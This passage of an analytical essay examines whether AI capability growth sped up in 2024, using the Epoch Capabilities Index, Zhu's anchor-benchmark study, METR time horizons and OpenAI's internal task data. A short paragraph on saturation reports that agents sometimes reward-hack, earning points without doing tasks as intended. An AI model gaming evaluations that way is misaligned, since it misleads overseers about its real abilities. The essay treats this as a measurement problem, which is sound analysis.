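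Lewis's other argument is that the new tests changed what the index measures. Suppose models have two skills, knowledge and reasoning, and until 2024 both improved by one unit a year. Old tests measure the two equally, while new tests measure only reasoning. Because the older models improved at both skills at the same rate, a unit of reasoning counts in the fit as a unit of general capability. Now suppose reasoning starts to improve by two units a year and knowledge stops improving. The average of the two skills still grows by one unit a year, but the index, which now depends mostly on the new tests, rises by two.

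In this example, reasoning did speed up, and the mistake is to call the speed-up general. If both skills had kept improving at their old pace, changing the tests would not have bent the trend, as long as enough models linked the old tests to the new ones. So this version of the objection is a strong reason to doubt that AI in general began to improve faster in 2024, but a much weaker reason to doubt that coding agents did. It largely agrees with Epoch AI's own warning about mathematics and programming.

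### One curve shape for every test

The index can separate progress in models from changes in benchmarks only by assuming that all the tests follow the same S-shaped curve. The curve may shift and stretch from one test to the next, but it can't otherwise change. On every test, going from 27% to 50% must represent the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%.

Without that assumption, the data fix only the order of the models. Doubling every gap between models above some point on the capability scale, while making each benchmark's curve half as steep above that point, leaves every predicted score unchanged. Steady progress on the original scale becomes an acceleration on the stretched one, and no amount of this kind of benchmark data can show which scale is right.

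The S-curve is a reasonable default but not the only option. Ho and colleagues compared it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and according to Lewis, the two fitted the data almost equally well, with the S-curve accounting for 86.4% of the variation and the straight line for 86.8%. Lewis thinks replacing one common shape with another would make little difference to the broad trend. The greater danger is that shapes differ between tests, for example because some mix easy and hard tasks or contain faulty ones.

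Lewis concedes that people can judge the size of some gaps between models, not only their order, so some ways of stretching the scale are more believable than others. But people's impressions sometimes disagree with the index. Its method put the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about twice the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many users felt that the earlier jump was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, and that sparse data may have made the estimates for the older models unreliable.

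### Testing the objection

The objection has to account for several results at once. WeirdML is a single test with low discrimination, so no change of benchmarks could have caused a bend in its record, and the record shows none. This result fits the objection and Epoch AI's explanation equally well.

The mathematics index is a harder test of Lewis's explanation, because its growth sped up even though it estimates a separate discrimination for each question. Lewis replies that MATH Level 5, the index's only component from before 2024, has a discrimination 30% to 40% lower than the others. He adds that the acceleration seems smaller than in the capabilities index, as he would expect if the difference in discrimination caused it. He admits that he may be seeing what he wants to see.

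The jump in GPQA scores when OpenAI's o1 appeared is harder to explain with this objection, because new benchmarks can't cause a jump on an old one. The shape of GPQA's own curve could still account for some of the jump. METR's time horizon also began growing faster, but Lewis applies a similar objection to METR's tasks.

Lewis acknowledges the argument's weakness. Discrimination would rise if the tests distorted the index, but it would also rise if builders made more discriminating tests and the fit corrected for them properly. The rise might also not be real. Most of the models with many scores are recent, so scores are near the ceiling on the older, easier tests and near the floor on the hardest ones, and both kinds of test may appear less discriminating than they are.

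Jean-Stanislas Denain, who helped to develop the index, commented on a draft of the essay, though Lewis notes that such help doesn't imply agreement. Epoch AI's published position is more confident than Lewis's. It says that the scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, and that changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress. The only caveat in its guidance is that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index.

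One reader replied to Lewis that the index closely matches METR's time horizon. The reader argued that if very different tasks give similar results, they probably measure the same underlying ability. Lewis accepted that this supports the ranking of models, but not the size of the gaps between them. Acceleration depends on the size of those gaps, so the close match doesn't show whether progress is accelerating.

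### Linking through tests that span 2024

The scale could instead connect the two periods using only benchmarks with scores from both. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) does this to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI capability has been falling. The paper fits a capability scale to 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. A benchmark can serve as an anchor, which ties the older and newer parts of the scale together, only if it has at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and its scores for models released after that date have a standard deviation of at least 10 points.

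Ten benchmarks qualify as anchors. Zhu fits these first, then holds their difficulty and discrimination fixed while fitting the other 54. This prevents the problem Lewis describes, in which many new reasoning tests change the links between the two periods. A benchmark from 2025 can become an anchor only if people have run it on enough older models.

The method's results all depend on ten anchor benchmarks, which have several problems. Developers reported 40% of the anchors' scores, compared with 19% for the other benchmarks. Seven anchors came out before nearly all the models in the data, so Zhu couldn't check them for leaked answers in the usual way, by comparing models from before and after each test's publication. Zhu also checked whether models of equal estimated capability score differently on an anchor depending on the year they came out. Scores differed by release year on six of the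 nine anchors that could be tested.

Leaked answers would produce this pattern, but Zhu notes that models from different years differ in other ways too. A shift towards reasoning would also make some tests work differently for newer models. Either way, the failures weaken the assumption, also made by the capabilities index, that each benchmark has one fixed curve for all models.

Zhu then refitted the scale without the six anchors. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. The price results changed a great deal because they depend on the distances between models. Zhu compared three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's capability:

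| Treatment of uncertainty | Yearly price fall, all ten anchors | Yearly price fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 59% | 32% |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Draw many plausible values for each model | 40% | 29% |

The table converts the paper's logarithmic rates into percentages. The change in the last row is within the margin of error. Zhu concludes from a refit that agreement on rankings doesn't justify claims about levels or increments. Lewis makes a similar argument without a refit.

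The result doesn't show that the 2024 acceleration is false. Zhu measured prices from January 2025 to July 2026, after the supposed break. The average capability of the models on sale rose by almost the same amount with or without the six anchors, about 1.5 standard deviations. Removing the anchors changed how strongly price followed capability. A more direct test would refit the scale with different sets of anchors and check each time whether, and by how much, the frontier bends in 2024.

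Such a test would also have to deal with weak data from the earlier period. The typical error in Zhu's estimates was 0.197 for models released in 2024 and 0.097 for those released in 2026. Zhu had expected the newest models to have the least certain estimates, because so many tests saturate, but developers and leaderboards test the leading models on far more benchmarks. Any claim of acceleration compares the recent pace with an older one, which the scores measure less precisely.

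## The same tasks for old and new models

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each test's difficulty from sparse and mostly indirect links. A more direct approach is to give old and new models the same tasks, so that a change in the tests can't be mistaken for a change in the models. METR has done this with models released since 2019, and it measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it.

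### How METR measures a time horizon

METR draws its tasks from RE-Bench, HCAST (a larger collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks) and SWAA (a set of short software tasks). Each task is self-contained, and a program checks the result.

To time the tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to do them as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions as the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

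METR then runs each model six times on every task, in a harness, with limits on tokens and time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time people took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. So METR fits an S-curve to each model's results, with task length in place of difficulty:

log-odds of success = α(log h − log t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If α is 1, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a 60-minute horizon has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a 15-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. On a four-hour task, its odds are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance.

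A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish the ones they solve several times faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across such tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

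To measure the rate of progress from these horizons, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the models that set a record. A straight line on this plot means that horizons double at regular intervals, and progress accelerates when the doubling time gets shorter. On a plot of plain minutes, even steady doubling would look like acceleration. Lewis notes that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, so a single version update added more minutes than all earlier AI research combined.

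### What a shared suite fixes

METR rates each task by how long it takes people and does not use a launch score. Its tasks range from very short to many hours long, so it can estimate a time horizon for GPT-2 as well as GPT-5. Its record therefore covers early years that newer benchmarks miss. METR runs the tests itself, dates each result by the model's release, and says it publishes an estimate once the model is public and the estimate is sound.

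METR chooses a harness for each model after trial runs on a separate set of tasks, so part of a model's gain may still come from its harness. METR's record also has gaps, and METR warns against treating it as a complete list of the most capable models. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models without a time horizon.

The suite mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which AI developers train for heavily. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. It has also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. A trend on the suite is therefore good evidence about well-specified programming tasks and weaker evidence about other work.

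### What the start date does to the slope

METR's first analysis, from March 2025, put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and said that the trend may have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) released a second version of the suite in January 2026, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling times depend heavily on where the trend line starts:

| Line starts in | Old suite | New suite | Yearly growth on the new suite |
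|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR didn't re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and kept their old horizons. METR notes that the new points lie slightly further from a straight line.

A few models from METR's January results suggest why a later start gives a faster pace:

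| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | about 830 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | about 80 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | about 113 days |

The horizon barely moved for 14 months after GPT-4, then rose twelvefold in nine months. The 830-day doubling time is very uncertain because GPT-4o's horizon could be anywhere from 3 to 10 minutes, but even 10 minutes would give a doubling time of over 280 days. A trend line that starts in 2024 begins at the end of this slow period and includes the whole jump.

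A single jump in time horizons can make progress appear to speed up even if the pace is the same before and after it. Suppose horizons double every 200 days but also quadruple once, in September 2024. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced results up to the end of 2025 would give a doubling time of 175 days if the results start in 2019, 130 days if they start in 2023, and 114 days if they start in 2024. These are not far from METR's figures. A line that starts in 2025 would give 200 days again.

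We therefore need the results after the jump to tell whether the underlying pace changed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. The table above gives about 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. Both figures for 2025 are well below 200 days, so the pace seems to have been faster after the jump than before it, though by less than the 89-day figure suggests.

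The same figures show that a single trend line can be misleading. METR's old suite gives a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, shorter than ryan_greenblatt's estimate for either 2024 or 2025, partly because METR's period includes strong models from late 2025. Fitting one line through both years also treats any jump between them as steady growth.

Epoch AI's test also supports the change in 2024, since separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. But Epoch AI compared its curves with a straight line through data from 2023 onward, so its estimate of the older pace is based largely on the slow period after GPT-4, when horizons in METR's longer record doubled about every seven months.

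That test didn't rule out a doubling time that keeps shrinking. METR had earlier found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that comparison used models only up to March 2025. The horizons are much stronger evidence that the pace was faster after 2024 than that it is still rising.

### What a change of suite does

The January 2026 update also shows how far the trend depends on the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Tasks of eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. The models that METR tested again moved by different amounts:

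| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the new suite, older models' horizons were shorter than on the old one and newer models' were longer. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.0 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one. The doubling time calculated from the same two models was therefore about 159 days on the old suite and 109 on the new one.

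METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for choosing them, though it considers the new suite better overall. Fixing faulty tasks may also explain part of the tilt, since it tends to help strong models more than weak ones. Most of the new values fall within the old margins of error, but METR points out that those margins describe the variation expected from a completely new draw of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

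METR changed its harness software in the same update, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, the switch cut GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. On the new tasks, METR ran three models in both frameworks, and each model's horizon was nearly the same in both. METR concludes that the new tasks and random noise caused most of the change in horizons.

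METR revised its estimates again on 3 March 2026 to correct a mistake in its regularization. This correction is probably why Lewis quotes 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, 8% below the 320 minutes in the January table. A change of this size matters little for the trend, because at 89 days per doubling, an 8% fall equals about 11 days of progress.

### How reliable the human times are

Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizons more than the trend. If every task took people half as long as METR assumes, every model's horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. METR expects its times to be too long because the people it hires know less about a task than someone who does such work every day. Lewis cites METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times faster than hired professionals on tasks from METR's codebase.

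*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis but allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when few people tried the task or nobody finished it. Allowing for the uncertainty widened the margins of error on the horizons by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

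The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the trend. Suppose the people who timed five-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who timed five-minute tasks. A model that appeared to improve 60-fold, from five-minute to five-hour tasks, would really have improved 120-fold, and the true doubling time would be about 15% shorter than the measured one.

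Estimates of how long tasks take humans could bias the trend in either direction. On the new suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If its estimates for the others are too long, the newest models' horizons will be too long, while GPT-4's will not change. The curve would then bend upwards for recent models even if progress had not sped up.

### Running out of long tasks

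The suite has also begun to saturate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR estimated how long many of them take humans. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Taken alone, the newer model's interval is consistent with anything from almost no progress over those months to nearly four doublings.

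METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Saturation usually makes progress look slower, but here it mainly makes the estimates noisier. When a model solves nearly every task, the 50% point on the fitted curve falls beyond most of the data, and a few results on long tasks can move it far.

Cheating has a similar effect. METR searches its runs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns points without doing the task as intended, and human reviewers decide how to re-score the flagged runs. Lewis calculates that about 6 points on METR's suite correspond to one doubling of the horizon. If a model gained 6 points by cheating, counting those successes would roughly double its horizon, a difference of about three months of progress. If newer models cheated more, the recent slope would depend on how reviewers scored the cheating.

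METR has since built a harder suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents results that include tasks far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months.

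That is a doubling time of roughly 110 days, longer than the 89 days that METR reported in January for the period since 2024. The task suites differ, and the periods probably do too, so the gap is only weak evidence of a slowdown, but it does not support the idea that the pace rose again in 2026. Because the period is so short, the estimate also depends heavily on the starting model. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the doubling time is about 93 days from Claude Opus 4.5 and 121 days from Claude Opus 4.6.

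Other measures do point to a second speed-up, at least inside one company. METR's separate study of Anthropic found that Anthropic models' scores on an index like Epoch AI's had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says OpenAI's score has grown 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024.

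The November work also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is no trend for these tasks yet, so nobody can say whether models are improving on them faster or slower than on programming.

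### The seam between short and long tasks

METR's suite combines several benchmarks, and Lewis suspects that the trend bends because of the change from one benchmark's tasks to another's. The easiest quarter or so of the suite consists mostly of SWAA tasks, which ask for one small software action each. Most of the harder tasks come from HCAST and take many steps. Lewis finds that the best models' total scores on the suite rose in a fairly straight line until around 2024, and in a steeper line afterwards. The change came at a score of about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out.

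He expects this because long tasks separate stronger agents from weaker ones more sharply, since an agent has to get many steps right in a row. METR also noted in 2025 that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps. If so, steady progress would raise scores slowly while models worked through the SWAA tasks and faster once they reached HCAST.

Lewis gives several signs that the two sets differ in this way. METR's curves predict more success on short tasks than models achieve. In the 2025 paper, a trend fitted only to HCAST was steeper than the trend for the whole suite. He also discusses the odd result that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls by about 25% if all its failures on short tasks are changed to passes.

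That result makes sense if one curve is fitted to two kinds of task. Failures on short tasks make the fitted curve fall more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can fall as steeply as the HCAST results suggest, and it crosses 50% at a shorter length.

This is good evidence that the seam distorts horizons, but the distortion looks too small to explain the bend. A fall of 25% is about 0.4 doublings, or five weeks of progress at 89 days per doubling. The horizon doubled about 7.7 times from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the seam also made GPT-4's horizon 25% too short, the two errors together would account for only about a tenth of those doublings. The doubling time measured from 2024 is less than half the doubling time measured from 2019.

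There is also reason to expect a modest effect, because the true position of the 50% point doesn't depend on how steeply success falls on either side of it. If human time tracks difficulty in the same way in both sets, steady progress moves the 50% point through SWAA and HCAST at the same speed. Differences in discrimination then matter only because METR fits a single slope to each model's results. Total scores do depend on how steeply success falls, so the bend in the scores that Lewis points to is weaker evidence against the horizon than against an ordinary benchmark.

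Human time may not track difficulty in the same way for SWAA and HCAST tasks, however. Suppose that doubling the length of a SWAA task makes it much harder for a model, while doubling the length of an HCAST task makes it only a little harder, perhaps because the extra hours are mostly routine. Steady progress would then lengthen the time horizon faster after the switch from SWAA to HCAST, and a better curve fit wouldn't remove the effect. Lewis's evidence neither shows that this happens nor rules it out.

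Models from developers that trail the frontier could help settle the question. The best models crossed the seam only once, at about the time reasoning models arrived, so we can't tell from their results which of the two caused the bend. The trailing developers' models crossed it later. If the tasks cause the bend, these models should start improving faster when they reach the same part of the suite, whatever the year. METR has tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models, but probably too few to draw a separate trend. Until someone can draw one, the jump on GPQA, a single test with no seam, remains the better reply to Lewis.

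### Tasks that nobody chose for their difficulty

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work because a program has to be able to score them. Another way to test progress is to use tasks that come up in ordinary work, such as every bug that a group of GitHub projects fixed in the past month. Nobody chooses these tasks based on whether current models fail them, and models that finished training before the bugs were fixed can't have seen the answers.

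A monthly set avoids the problem of old tasks, but its scores are harder to compare because the tasks change. If the best score rises from 50% one month to 55% the next, the second batch may simply be easier. Testers can correct for this by running an older model on each new batch and measuring the gap between the two models. To draw conclusions about 2024, they would have to run models from before the supposed change, but companies may have withdrawn those models.

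OpenAI has published results on a different kind of unselected task, the work that its own researchers hand to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and reports how often agents completed them without help in March and October 2026. The last column converts the gain to log-odds per year:

| Estimated human time | March | October | Log-odds per year |
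|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.8 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.2 |

Agents improved quickly on these tasks, but no faster than on the agentic benchmarks from 2023, whose scores rose by 1.4 to 3.0 log-odds a year. The comparison is rough because real work probably varies more in difficulty than benchmark tasks do, so the same gain in ability would produce a smaller rise in log-odds.

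Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the data much less favourably. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. By comparison, METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

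Under METR's formula, OpenAI's report of rapid gains and Naam's of slow ones can both be right. If the two groups in the table stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents got much better at long tasks, but their success also came to depend less on task length, so they still often fail on short ones. The 80% figures are very rough because they are extrapolated from two groups of long tasks, though the October figure matches Naam's.

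On this reading, horizons on real research tasks doubled more slowly than on METR's new suite at a 50% success rate, and hardly grew at 80%. Naam blames benchmarks for favouring clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He also says that METR's timings, which come from people new to the task, can be up to ten times longer than a specialist would need, but the gap he finds is larger than that. A constant gap of any size would leave the doubling time unchanged, so his evidence on growth matters more here than the 16-minute figure.

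The choice of tasks limits both readings. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If researchers began to hand over harder jobs, the success rates understate progress. They could also overstate it, because agents' success varies widely by type of work:

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
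| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Suppose researchers gave agents only monitoring jobs and serving code. If monitoring rose from 20% to 40% of the jobs, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% with no change in the agents. That 11-point increase is about half the gain OpenAI reports for tasks of two to four hours.

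OpenAI's records are also too recent to test for an acceleration in 2024. According to Naam, OpenAI's monthly data begin in January 2026, long after the first reasoning models came out. Running GPT-4 on saved copies of the same tasks would provide data for the earlier years, but if an agent asked a researcher a question halfway through a task, the researcher would have to answer again.
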